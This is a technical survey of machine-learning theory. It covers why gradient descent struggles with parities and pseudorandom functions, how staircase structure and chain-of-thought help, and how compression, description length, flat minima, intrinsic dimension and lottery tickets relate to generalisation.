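A tiny variance is strong evidence that training will fail, but not proof. The impossibility theorems assume that each gradient has a small error, and *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) points out that the theorems hold only for certain adversarial errors. SGD also computes each gradient from a few examples, and such gradients contain much more information than the average over all examples. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) notes that the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from these small-batch gradients. One can even design a network and its starting weights so that SGD carries out another algorithm step by step and so learns parity in polynomial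 time. But nobody has found an ordinary network with ordinary random starting weights that learns large random parities from labelled examples alone.

### Functions that no efficient algorithm can learn

Gaussian elimination solves parity when the labels are free of errors, so the difficulty in that case comes from gradient descent. Pseudorandom functions are hard for every efficient algorithm to learn. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed in the 1980s how to build them, assuming that some functions are easy to compute and hard to invert. A secret key selects one function from a large family. The function is quick to compute with the key, but without it no efficient algorithm can distinguish the function's outputs from random bits. Predicting new outputs better than chance would be a way to distinguish them, so no efficient learner can do it, even if it chooses its own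 examples. Yet a small circuit can compute the function, so a network of about the same size can represent it.

A Bayesian learner with unlimited computation could learn either task. As with sparse parity, each example eliminates about half of the wrong keys, so 140 examples almost certainly leave only the right 128-bit key. Forty examples are enough for a parity of 30 bits. The data are sufficient in both cases, and the obstacle is computation. A machine that tested 10¹⁸ keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key. *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes the same trade-off for Solomonoff induction, an ideal Bayesian method that favours short programs. It could learn anything computable, but it is itself incomputable, and even approximate versions take exponential time.

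A pseudorandom function can be described very compactly, by a key and a short program, so these functions rule out any general theorem that compact solutions are easy to find. They don't show that photographs or sentences are hard to learn. Cryptographers design these functions so that a nearly correct key is useless, whereas a crude rule for recognizing dogs can be right more than half the time.

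### How SGD finds a sparse parity

Parities of a few bits are between the easy and the hopeless cases. If the learner knows that exactly three of 30 bits matter, there are only 4,060 possible targets. The bound on the variance becomes G²/4,060, so the target can account for about 1/64 of G instead of 1/32,768. In this setting, Barak and colleagues found that SGD succeeds on small problems, in a number of steps that grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of k.

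The relevant bits have a slight advantage from the first step of training. A ReLU neuron's output changes with its ith weight at a rate of x_i when the neuron is on and zero when it is off, so the gradient for that weight depends on the average of h(x)·x_i over the inputs that turn the neuron on. If bit i is relevant, it appears twice in this product and cancels, leaving a parity of k − 1 bits. If it is irrelevant, the product is a parity of k + 1 bits. A randomly initialised neuron is only weakly correlated with any parity, and the correlation is weaker for parities of more bits. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) gives its order as n^(−(k−1)/2) for relevant bits and n^(−(k+1)/2) for the others. For n = 30 and k = 3, that is about 1/30 compared with 1/900.

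Repeated steps amplify this difference long before the network's accuracy improves. For a simplified architecture, Barak and colleagues proved that training by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, spends almost all of its time before convergence with an error of at least 49%. They call the slow growth of the relevant weights "hidden progress". None of a million trials succeeded early, as some would have if SGD were finding the answer by random search. The time to success also depended mostly on the starting weights and very little on which examples the network was trained on. For larger n, training took longer than the power law predicts, so the experiments don't show that SGD remains this fast on large problems.

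Hardness depends on the inputs as well as the target, and all of the above assumes that each bit is a fair coin. Suppose instead that each bit is +1 three times out of four, so its mean is 1/2, and let k = 3. The covariance between the answer and a relevant bit is then 1/4 − 1/16, or about 0.19, and for an irrelevant bit it is zero. A few hundred examples are enough to pick out the relevant bits one by one. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) shows that parities of log n bits become learnable in this way under most distributions with independent bits. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) describes another unbalanced distribution that reveals the relevant bits, so that a one-layer transformer can solve the task.

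### Staircases

Abbe and colleagues proposed a measure, called the leap, of how much a target function's structure helps gradient descent during training. Any function of bits is a weighted sum of products of bits. In any ordering of these products, each product introduces some number of bits that did not appear in earlier ones. The leap is the largest of these numbers, under the ordering that makes the largest as small as possible. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that when only a fixed number of the n inputs matter, SGD on an ordinary network needs about n^(leap − 1) steps, or about n if the leap is 1.

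Two functions of the same four bits show the difference:

staircase: z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

parity: z₁z₂z₃z₄

Each product in the staircase adds one bit to the previous one, so the staircase's leap is 1. The parity introduces four bits at once, so its leap is 4. With 100 inputs, and ignoring constant factors, training takes about 100 steps to learn the staircase and about a million to learn the parity.

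Each of a neuron's 100 weights starts at about 0.1 in size. In the staircase, the term z₁ pushes the first weight strongly, because z₁ multiplied by itself is always 1. The term z₁z₂ pushes the second weight in proportion to the average of z₁ over the inputs that turn the neuron on, which is only about 0.1 at first. As the first weight grows, z₁ comes to mostly determine whether the neuron is on, so this average rises towards 1 in size and the second weight is pushed strongly too. Once the neuron depends on both bits, z₁z₂ no longer averages to about zero over the inputs that turn it on, so the third weight starts to grow, and then the fourth.

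The parity has no such first step. The push on the first weight is proportional to the average of z₂z₃z₄, which is about 0.1³, or 0.001. The pushes on the other three relevant weights are just as weak, so all four have to grow together.

The staircase takes five more bits to specify than the parity, but the search for it is smaller by a factor of 10,000. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose four bits out of 100, so specifying the parity takes 22 bits. The staircase also depends on the order of the four, so there are 94 million possibilities and specifying one takes 27 bits.

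Adding a single intermediate product can help almost as much. The table gives the conjectured number of SGD steps for targets that depend on six out of 100 bits, again without constant factors:

| Target | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 6 | 10¹⁰ |
| z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 3 | 10⁴ |
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + … + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆ | 1 | 10² |

A kernel method, which only adjusts the weights of a fixed set of features, needs on the order of 10¹² examples for all three targets. Networks do better on the second and third because they can build new features from those they have already learned.

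Abbe and colleagues proved only part of the conjecture. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs, and it assumes that the two layers are trained one after the other. In an experiment with ordinary SGD and 100 input bits, they used a target whose products had 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The error fell in separate drops with plateaus between them, as the theory predicts.

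The parity of 784 bits is a binary tree of 783 two-input functions, so a small deep network can represent it easily. But its leap is 784, which makes it hard for gradient descent to learn. Gradient descent can make progress only if some of the intermediate results correlate with the final output. The theorems on compositional sparsity don't address whether this holds in natural tasks, which is an empirical question.

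### Sensitive functions in transformers

A function's sensitivity is the number of input bits whose flip would change the answer, averaged over all inputs. For n input bits, full parity has the highest possible sensitivity, n, while a majority vote has about √n and a function that copies the first bit has 1. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) linked sensitivity to the loss landscape of the transformer, the architecture of most language models, by proving that a transformer can compute a highly sensitive function of long inputs only at weight settings where tiny changes to the weights ruin the result.

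Transformers combine input positions through attention, which takes weighted averages. If an average is spread over n positions, flipping one input bit changes it by only about 1/n. For that flip to reverse the output, the network must magnify the change greatly. Layer normalisation can do this because it rescales a set of numbers to a standard spread, which magnifies their differences if they were almost equal, but it also magnifies the effect of any small change in the weights.

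The theorem gives a lower bound on the average squared change in a transformer's output when every weight moves slightly in a random direction. For outputs of ±1 and very long inputs, the bound is the function's sensitivity divided by the input length n, minus a term that becomes negligible in wide networks. For parity the bound is 1, which is also the squared error of a network that always outputs zero. For majority it goes to zero as n grows, so the theorem does not predict fragility. Because the bound holds for every fixed transformer that computes the function, rescaling the weights cannot remove the sharpness, although it can in the examples of flat and sharp minima in ReLU networks.

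In experiments with inputs of 4 to 30 bits, the minima for parity got sharper as the inputs got longer. The minima for majority, the mean and the first bit were orders of magnitude flatter and hardly changed. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on some of the values of random functions of ten bits, the networks filled in the missing values with a less sensitive function than the true one. Fitting that less sensitive function also led to flatter minima. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites later work by Vasudeva and colleagues that found a similar correlation for functions whose inputs aren't bits.

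The parity of all the bits can be described in a sentence, but the transformer weights that compute it occupy a tiny, isolated region of weight space, so a short description doesn't guarantee robust weights. The theorem showing this applies to very long inputs and to transformers that read the whole input at once, which language models don't do. It also describes the loss landscape, not the path of training, so the claim that sharpness makes parity hard to learn is only a plausible inference. Recurrent networks, which process one bit at a time, learn parity easily.

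### Depth that training does not use

The sawtooth from the depth separation theorems is also fragile. With 20 tent maps in a row, changing the first layer's biases by one millionth can move the output from 0 to 1, so some weights have to be accurate to about 20 binary digits. Hanin and Rolnick found that ReLU networks typically have far fewer pieces. They proved that with random initial weights, the average number of pieces along a line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, however they are divided into layers. In their experiments, the number stayed in that range during training.

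In the same year, Eran Malach and Shai Shalev-Shwartz asked when training can make use of depth. They studied fractal patterns, which have a coarse outline and ever finer detail. A deep network can represent these patterns by applying the same simple operation repeatedly, but a shallow network must be enormous to match it. If most of the data depend on the outline, a shallow network already does fairly well, and gradient descent on a deep one has something to improve. If most of the data depend on the fine detail, shallow networks do little better than chance, and Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that gradient-based training of the deep network is then likely to fail. They conjectured that the same is true of other functions. If they are right, the functions for which depth saves the most neurons are mostly ones that training cannot find, and in practice depth refines solutions that shallower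 networks can already approximate.

### The theory-to-practice gap

Even with unlimited computation, training can fail to find a function because the examples may not contain the necessary information. One such function has ten inputs between 0 and 1 and is zero except for a narrow spike of height 1, which fits inside a cube with sides of 0.1. A ReLU network needs only 21 neurons to represent it. But the input space contains 10¹⁰ such cubes. With fewer than ten billion examples, some cubes remain empty, and no algorithm can determine from the examples whether one of them contains a spike.

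Philipp Grohs and Felix Voigtlaender turned this into a general theorem. They considered functions of d inputs that networks of depth L with n bounded weights can approximate to within about n^(−α). They then worked out how well any algorithm, SGD included, can reconstruct such functions from m examples. If the error has to be small at every point, the best guarantee is about m^(−β), where β can come arbitrarily close to but not exceed

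(1/d) · α/(⌊L/2⌋ + α).

Here ⌊L/2⌋ is half the depth, rounded down. With α = 2, L = 4 and d = 10, β is 0.05. Ignoring constants, representing a function to within an error of 0.01 then takes about ten weights, while finding it to the same accuracy takes 10⁴⁰ examples. Polynomials have no comparable gap, because examples determine them about as efficiently as their coefficients represent them.

If only the average error matters, the gap is much smaller, because a narrow spike contributes very little to the average. Some algorithm can then reach an error of nearly m^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions when α is large, although the theorem doesn't establish whether that algorithm is fast. This version is closer to ordinary machine learning, because the population loss is also an average. The strict version matters where a single wrong answer has serious consequences, for example when engineers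 use a network to solve physical equations. Both versions assume that the learner knows nothing about the function except that networks approximate it well.

### Why extra neurons help the search

Engineers usually train networks much larger than the solution requires. In 2014, Roi Livni, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Ohad Shamir tested whether the extra size makes a solution easier to find. They labelled random inputs with the outputs of a "teacher" network and trained "student" networks on the labelled data. A student as large as the teacher can represent the solution exactly, but SGD had trouble finding it. Larger students reached a low error much more easily.

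Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir showed in 2018 that one reason is bad local minima. Their teacher networks were sums of k ReLU neurons with perpendicular weight vectors, and the inputs were normally distributed. They gave a computer-assisted proof that, for every k from 6 to 20, a student with the same number of neurons can get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the best one. In their experiments this happened often, and more often as k increased. Giving the student a few extra neurons made it much rarer. One can picture a bad minimum as a student in which one neuron approximates two teacher neurons while two others together approximate a third. Rearranging them would first raise the loss, but an extra neuron can fit what is missing without disturbing the rest.

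A wider network is also more likely to contain neurons with good starting weights. In the theorem of Abbe and colleagues, a neuron is guaranteed to find the relevant inputs only if its initial weights have a suitable combination of signs. For a target with three nested products, about one neuron in eight qualifies. The chance that none qualifies is 67% with three neurons and less than one in 600,000 with 100. After training, the neurons that started badly may be of little use, which is one reason to expect large networks to be compressible. Lottery tickets, small subnetworks that train well on their own from their original starting weights, are based on a similar idea.

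Extra width is not always necessary. Barak and colleagues found that networks with the minimum of k hidden neurons also learn sparse parities, though they need batches of at least 16 examples, while wider networks can learn from one example at a time. Extra width is also not always sufficient. It helps the search get past obstacles in the landscape, but it cannot provide a direction when the gradient contains none. For full parity, adding neurons does not shrink the factor of 2^n in the gradient bound, and only an exponentially large G could offset that factor.

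### Learning parity through intermediate steps

More informative labels can supply that direction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this by training a network on groups of k small images, each showing a sloping line, to output whether the number of upward lines was even or odd. With labels for only the final answer, learning became much slower as k increased and eventually stopped. The network learned quickly when they added labels for the slope of each line, even though they trained this version for only 2,500 steps, compared with 20,000 for the first.

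Language models can get similar help from a chain of thought, the intermediate results a model writes out before its answer. Kim and Suzuki analysed a one-layer transformer that computes the parity of k of n input bits through a tree of two-bit parities. Without the intermediate results, no method that relies on approximate gradients with adversarial errors of the kind described above can learn the task in polynomial time when k is proportional to n. A single gradient step is enough if the training data include correct intermediate results. For 16 relevant bits out of 30, a direct search has about 145 million candidates. The tree has 15 steps, each combining two input bits or earlier results, with at most 946 possible pairs at any step.

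Hahn and Rofin give a geometric explanation for the same effect. Each step of the chain depends on only a few earlier values, so its sensitivity stays low however long the input is. In their experiments, the minima remained flat for inputs of around 300 bits. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable learning guarantee for the parity of all the input bits with a chain of thought, and a much weaker one without it. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), transformers learned from chains that combined the relevant bits in different orders, and the number of examples and the training time grew roughly in proportion to k.

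Intermediate results make the task easier because they reveal part of the solution. If the chain lists the parity of the first relevant bit, then of the first two, and so on, any two neighbouring entries reveal the value of one relevant bit. A handful of examples is then enough to identify that bit among 30. But whoever writes the chains must already know which bits are relevant. A partial chain also helps. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) uses a sequence of three-bit parities, each of which depends on the previous answer, so revealing that answer reduces the next problem to two bits.

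Until recently, the theorems covered only models that still wrote out the steps when they answered. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn parity from full chains of intermediate results, then learn to compute it in a single pass as training removes those results one at a time. The model has a built-in zigzag function that turns a sum into a parity, so it only has to learn which bits to add. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a related result for transformers with log₂ k layers.

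Tsilivis and colleagues also tested ordinary ReLU networks on parities of 12 out of 25 bits with a tenth of the labels wrong. Direct training failed. Training succeeded when they supplied partial parities as extra inputs and gradually set them to zero, and also when they trained on a random mixture of all the stages. The final network works without the extra inputs, so it computes the same function that direct training could not find. The extra inputs changed how training reached this function without changing the network size or description length it requires.

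The shortcut a network learns this way is not always as general as the procedure it replaces. In another experiment, transformers had to keep a running total of up to 25 numbers, restarting from zero whenever the total reached a fixed limit. Models that wrote out every step also did well on sequences with unusual sums. As training removed the steps, accuracy often stayed high on ordinary sequences but declined on the unusual ones. For the same number of parameters, wide networks learned to work without the written steps more often than deep ones, and some succeeded with a single layer. This suggests the models did not simply move the 25 steps into successive layers. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that they must instead combine many inputs at once, which is harder to learn reliably from random examples.

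## Compression as a measure of what was learned, 1989 to 2026

A successfully trained network usually has many more weights than it needs. Researchers began removing the extra weights in the late 1980s to make networks smaller and faster. Some also concluded that if a network fits its training examples and can be described in a few bits, it has probably learned a general rule, because it cannot have memorised many details of the examples.

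### Deleting weights

Optimal Brain Damage, which Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla introduced in 1989, deletes the least important weights of a trained network. Ranking weights by size can mislead, because a small weight matters a lot if the loss is steep in its direction. LeCun and colleagues instead estimated how much the loss would rise if a weight w became zero. The estimate depends on the curvature h in the direction of that weight:

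rise in loss ≈ ½hw².

A weight of 2 with curvature 0.01 scores 0.02, and a weight of 0.1 with curvature 10 scores 0.05, so the larger weight is removed first.

The formula ignores interactions between weights. Suppose a network computes (a + b)x, the target function is y = x, and training has reached a = b = ½. With a loss of (a + b − 1)², each weight scores 0.25, but deleting both raises the loss by 1, not by the 0.5 that the scores add up to. Deleting a and raising b to 1 keeps the loss at zero. Babak Hassibi and David Stork's Optimal Brain Surgeon (1993) uses the whole Hessian and adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion. Frankle and Carbin note in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) that pruning can remove more than 90% of a network's weights without harming its accuracy.

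### Why tolerance for error saves bits

Jorma Rissanen proposed the minimum description length principle in 1978. It favours the model that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the model and to encode the data with its help. Suppose a sender has to transmit the labels of 50,000 images, in ten equally common classes, to someone who already has the images. Without a model, each label takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, or 166,000 bits in total. With a network that is right 90% of the time, correcting its mistakes takes about 0.8 bits per label, or 39,000 bits in total. Sending the network therefore shortens the message only if its description takes fewer than 127,000 bits, which allows fewer than 4,000 weights at 32 bits each.

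Most weights don't need 32 bits. If a weight lies between −1 and 1 and the network works equally well when the weight is off by up to δ, the sender can use a grid of values spaced 2δ apart. The grid has 1/δ values, so picking one takes log₂(1/δ) bits, which is seven bits if δ is 1/128. Doubling the tolerated error to 1/64 halves the number of values and saves one bit.

The tolerated error depends on the curvature h. An error of δ raises the loss by about ½hδ², so if the loss may rise by at most ε, the tolerance is √(2ε/h). A direction with a quarter of the curvature tolerates twice the error and takes one bit less to describe. For many weights at once, the description length depends on the volume V of the settings that work well enough. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, write this length as the logarithm of the ratio of the volume of all settings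 to V. Doubling the tolerance for each of k weights multiplies V by 2^k and saves k bits.

A sender with more data should use a finer grid, because rounding the weights lengthens the code for every label. With n examples, a rise of ε in the average loss adds about nε bits to the encoded labels, so reducing ε shortens the total message until ε is around 1/n. The tolerance for each weight then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and its description grows to about ½ log₂ n bits. For 50,000 examples this is 7.8 bits per weight. The classical theory therefore puts the description length of d weights at (d/2) log₂ n bits, plus terms that don't grow with n. Urdshals and colleagues point out that this result assumes that different weights always give different functions, which is false for neural networks, so singular learning theory replaces d/2 with another number.

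Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp built the trade-off into training in 1993. They gave each weight a mean μ and a spread σ, added random noise of that spread during training, and minimised the expected error plus the bits needed to send the noisy weights. If the receiver expects weights around zero with a spread of s, a noisy weight costs

log₂(s/σ) + (μ² + σ² − s²)/(2s² ln 2) bits.

As long as σ is small, each doubling of σ saves about one bit. A weight with μ = 0 and σ = s takes no bits to send, because the receiver could have drawn it at random without a message.

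In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber added a penalty during training that steered the network towards flat minima, which are wide, unbroken stretches of weight settings over which the error hardly changes. In their tests on stock market prediction, this worked better than Optimal Brain Damage. Nitish Keskar and colleagues revived the idea in 2016 when they found that training with large batches led to sharper minima and worse results on new data.

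### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used the rescaling of ReLU networks to challenge the usual definitions of flatness. In the network y = w₂·ReLU(w₁x), every positive pair with w₁w₂ = 1 reproduces the target y = ReLU(x). An error of 0.01 in w₂ changes the output by 1% at (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1), but at (100, 0.01) it either doubles the output or reduces it to zero. For any network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, rescaling can make a minimum with some curvature arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's predictions.

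Measuring the volume of the region has the opposite defect, since it makes every minimum infinitely flat. Suppose w₁w₂ may lie anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. For a given w₁, the acceptable values of w₂ form an interval of length 0.2/w₁. Between w₁ = 1 and w₁ = 10, these intervals cover an area of 0.46. Each further tenfold increase in w₁ adds another 0.46, so the total area is infinite.

The objection doesn't apply to description length in the same way. Dinh and colleagues note that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Hinton and van Camp use to measure the description length of the weights, doesn't depend on how the network is parametrised. In the example, if the receiver expects weights with a spread of 1, sending w₁ = 100 takes more than 7,000 bits. The sender would instead transmit (1, 1), which computes the same function. A sharp minimum can therefore have a short description if some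 rescaled version of it is flat.

Other replies change the measure of flatness. If the inputs are scaled so that the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)², the curvature along w₁ is 2w₂², and multiplying it by w₁² gives 2 at every solution. The score in Optimal Brain Damage does not change under rescaling for the same reason. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) is one of several such proposals. These measures no longer depend on how the weights are scaled, but they may still be only weakly related to performance on new data.

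Chen et al. (2026), in *A Simple Connection from Loss Flatness to Compressed Neural Representations*, argue that flatness measures how little a network magnifies small changes in its input. In the two-weight network, raising w₁ by 1% has the same effect on the output as raising x by 1%. If small changes to a network's first layer barely affect its output, small changes to its input must also have little effect. Chen et al. prove that sharpness, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, sets an upper limit on how much a network magnifies input changes, and they extend the bounds to measures that rescaling does not change. In feedforward, convolutional and transformer networks, flatter minima were associated with internal representations that place similar inputs closer together.

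This kind of compression concerns the network's activity rather than a short description of its weights. It would explain why the evidence on flatness and generalisation is mixed. Ignoring small changes helps with photographs, where a slightly different pixel rarely matters, but fails on parity, where one flipped bit reverses the answer.

### Random labels

The case for description length got much stronger when a simple experiment ruled out the main alternative, the number of parameters. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again, without changing the size, the optimiser or its settings. These are the accuracies, in percent, without any regularisation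 (added measures against overfitting):

| Network | Parameters | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

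Random labels increased training time by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels.

A theory that predicts the gap between training and test accuracy from the architecture alone must predict the same gap for true and random labels. The gap is 90 points with random labels, so the theory can't guarantee a smaller one with true labels. Rademacher complexity, a classical measure of how well a class of functions can fit random labels, is close to its maximum here, so bounds based on it are also uninformative. Stability bounds that depend only on the training algorithm fail too. Random cropping and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, so regularisation helped,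 but not enough to explain the result.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can give any n examples with d inputs any labels. The construction first projects the examples onto a line so that no two coincide, which takes d weights. It then uses one neuron per example to put a bend in the graph between each pair of neighbours, and adjusts the slopes one after another until the graph passes through every label. For CIFAR-10 this takes about 103,000 weights, far fewer than the tested networks had. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes from this that a learning algorithm can generalise well without having a simple model class. Any simplicity has to be in the particular solution that training reaches.

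Description length can make this distinction because it depends on the trained network. Random labels have no shorter description than the list itself, so a network that reproduces 50,000 of them must take at least about 166,000 bits to describe in any code. True labels impose no such minimum. Networks trained on random labels can still learn more than the labels. According to *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), such training can help a network learn faster on new images with true labels, although under some conditions it hurts.

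### Intrinsic dimension

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) starts from a toy problem to count how many numbers a solution needs. The problem has 1,000 parameters in ten groups of 100, and each group must add up to a given total. With these ten constraints, one can move from any solution in 990 independent directions and still have a solution, so the intrinsic dimension is the remaining 10. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) generalizes this by defining intrinsic dimension as the number of parameters minus the dimension of the set of solutions.

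Nobody can calculate this directly for a real network, so Li and colleagues trained networks inside random slices of weight space. They froze the D initial weights θ₀ and set

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where P is a fixed random matrix and z is a list of d numbers, the only ones that training changes. They then increased d until the network reached 90% of the accuracy of a fully trained one. The method works because a random line in a room almost always meets an endless wall but almost never meets a thin wire. A flat set of solutions with dimension s generally meets a random slice once d + s is at least D. Sets of solutions in real networks are curved, so for them this is only a guide.

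| Task | Type of network | Weights | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| Digits with scrambled pixels | Convolutional | 44,426 | 1,400 |
| Digits with random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |

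For the random labels, the threshold refers to training accuracy. The scrambling rearranges every image in the same way, which makes no difference to a fully connected network but destroys the local structure that suits a convolutional one.

Storing the network requires 750 numbers at 32 bits each, or 24,000 bits, plus two random seeds to regenerate θ₀ and P. With the 39,000 bits for correcting mistakes, the digits' labels take 63,000 bits instead of 166,000, so by Rissanen's standard this network has learned something. The random-label network takes six million bits, some 37 times as many as a plain list of the labels. That is far more than necessary, so the intrinsic dimension gives only an upper bound on the description length.

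Across 20 fully connected networks, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. Nearly every added weight therefore added a dimension to the set of solutions, and Li and colleagues suggest that this is why large networks are easier to train. They also trained 1,000 small fully connected networks normally. At most levels of accuracy, these needed more weights than networks trained within random slices needed dimensions. So a network with 750 weights may be unable to reach a solution that 750 numbers can store, though the experiment doesn't show whether the network can't represent the solution or training can't find it.

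The 90% threshold lowers the numbers. When Li and colleagues required the full accuracy of a well-tuned network, the dimension was sometimes nearly as high as the number of weights. For ImageNet, they could establish only that the dimension was above 500,000.

Pre-training reduces the intrinsic dimension of later tasks. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the method to language models pre-trained on large amounts of text. With 207 trained numbers, RoBERTa-Large reached 90% of its full accuracy at recognising whether two sentences mean the same. The number needed to reach 90% fell steadily as pre-training went on, and it was generally lower for larger models. The threshold is again generous, because about two thirds of the sentence pairs are paraphrases and a model that always answers "yes"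 gets those right.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and is rewarded for correct answers, to train only 13 numbers (26 bytes) in a language model with 7.6 billion weights. The model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% after training all the weights. The gain on the easiest test, GSM8K, is unclear because they report the untrained model's accuracy as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. Training on worked solutions required updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. They suspect this is because a model has to absorb every detail of a worked solution, relevant or not, whereas a reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt.

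A 26-byte update cannot contain much mathematics, so it more likely makes the model use abilities it already had. Morris and colleagues mention that this family of models may have seen similar problems before. All these figures describe a task relative to a pre-trained model and leave out the bits in the model itself. Urdshals and colleagues call the relation between the two unclear.

### Lottery tickets

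Training a pruned network at its small size from the start would save a lot of computation, but it usually fails. Frankle and Carbin found that it works if the surviving weights are reset to their starting values. They train the full network, delete a share of the smallest weights, reset the rest to their values from before training, and repeat. They call the resulting subnetworks winning tickets because their starting weights happened to suit the task.

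On MNIST, Frankle and Carbin began with a network of 266,000 weights and removed about 20% of the remaining weights in each round. They called the remaining subnetwork, reset to its original starting weights, a ticket. With 21% of the weights left, the ticket reached its lowest loss on held-out examples 38% sooner than the full network. When they gave the same subnetwork new random starting weights, it took 2.5 times as long as the ticket and was half a percentage point less accurate. On average, the tickets matched the original accuracy until only about 3% of the weights remained, whereas the subnetworks with new starting weights fell behind at 21%. Convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 behaved similarly.

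The experiment shows that a small network can learn the task from the right starting point. Finding that starting point still required training the full network and then retraining ever smaller versions of it, about seven times to get down to 21% of the weights. Frankle and Carbin conjecture, but did not test, that SGD itself picks out a well-initialised subnetwork, and that large networks train more easily because they contain more candidates.

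Later work narrowed the claim. In deeper networks, Frankle and Carbin had already found tickets at high learning rates only when they raised the rate gradually at the start of training. Zhuang Liu and colleagues reported in 2018 that with a well-chosen learning rate, new random weights could do as well as the original ones. For larger networks, Frankle and colleagues had to reset the weights to their values from early in training instead of their initial values. *Pixelated Butterfly* (2021) summarises their result as showing that a subnetwork reaches full accuracy only if, by that point, the random order of the training examples no longer affects where it ends up. These tickets start from partly trained weights, so they are weaker evidence that the initial weights alone determine success.

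Several groups proved that a sufficiently large random network contains, without any training, a subnetwork that approximates any given smaller network. Ankit Pensia and colleagues did this in 2020 by approximating each desired weight with a sum of random ones. Ten random numbers have 1,024 subsets, so the sum of at least one subset is usually close to the desired weight. But choosing that subset takes ten yes-or-no decisions, or ten bits, which is about as many as it takes to write down the weight to the same precision. The information about the task is therefore all in the choice of which random weights to keep, and finding that choice can be as hard as training.

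### From short descriptions to guarantees

A short description also gives a guarantee about new data. For one fixed network, the chance that its error on n random examples understates its true error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). At most 2^L networks have descriptions of L bits, so the chance that any of them is this misleading is at most 2^L times as large. Setting that chance to δ and solving for t gives

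true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For the 24,000-bit MNIST network, with 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.41. If the training error is 10%, the error on new digits is therefore at most 51%, with 95% confidence. This is a poor estimate, but it is not vacuous, meaning that it rules out errors as high as the 90% expected from guessing. If all 199,210 weights are stored at 32 bits each, the square root is 6.6 and the bound guarantees nothing. For a network that has memorised 50,000 random labels, the square root is always above 1, because no description can be shorter than 166,000 bits. The bound can therefore distinguish this network from one that has learned, which parameter counting could not do.

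Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, looked for properties that make trained networks compressible. They added noise 10% as large as the input to one layer of an image classifier and found that its effect faded quickly in the layers above. Earlier proofs had assumed that each layer magnifies errors as much as it can. Since real networks dampen errors, one can replace each layer with a much cruder version. If q numbers with r possible values each are enough to describe the whole network, the gap between training error and true error is on the order of √(q log r / m), where m is the number of training examples.

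This guarantee covers only the compressed network, not the original, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge. The two networks agree on the training examples but could differ on other inputs. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) introduced a framework that extends the bounds to the original network.

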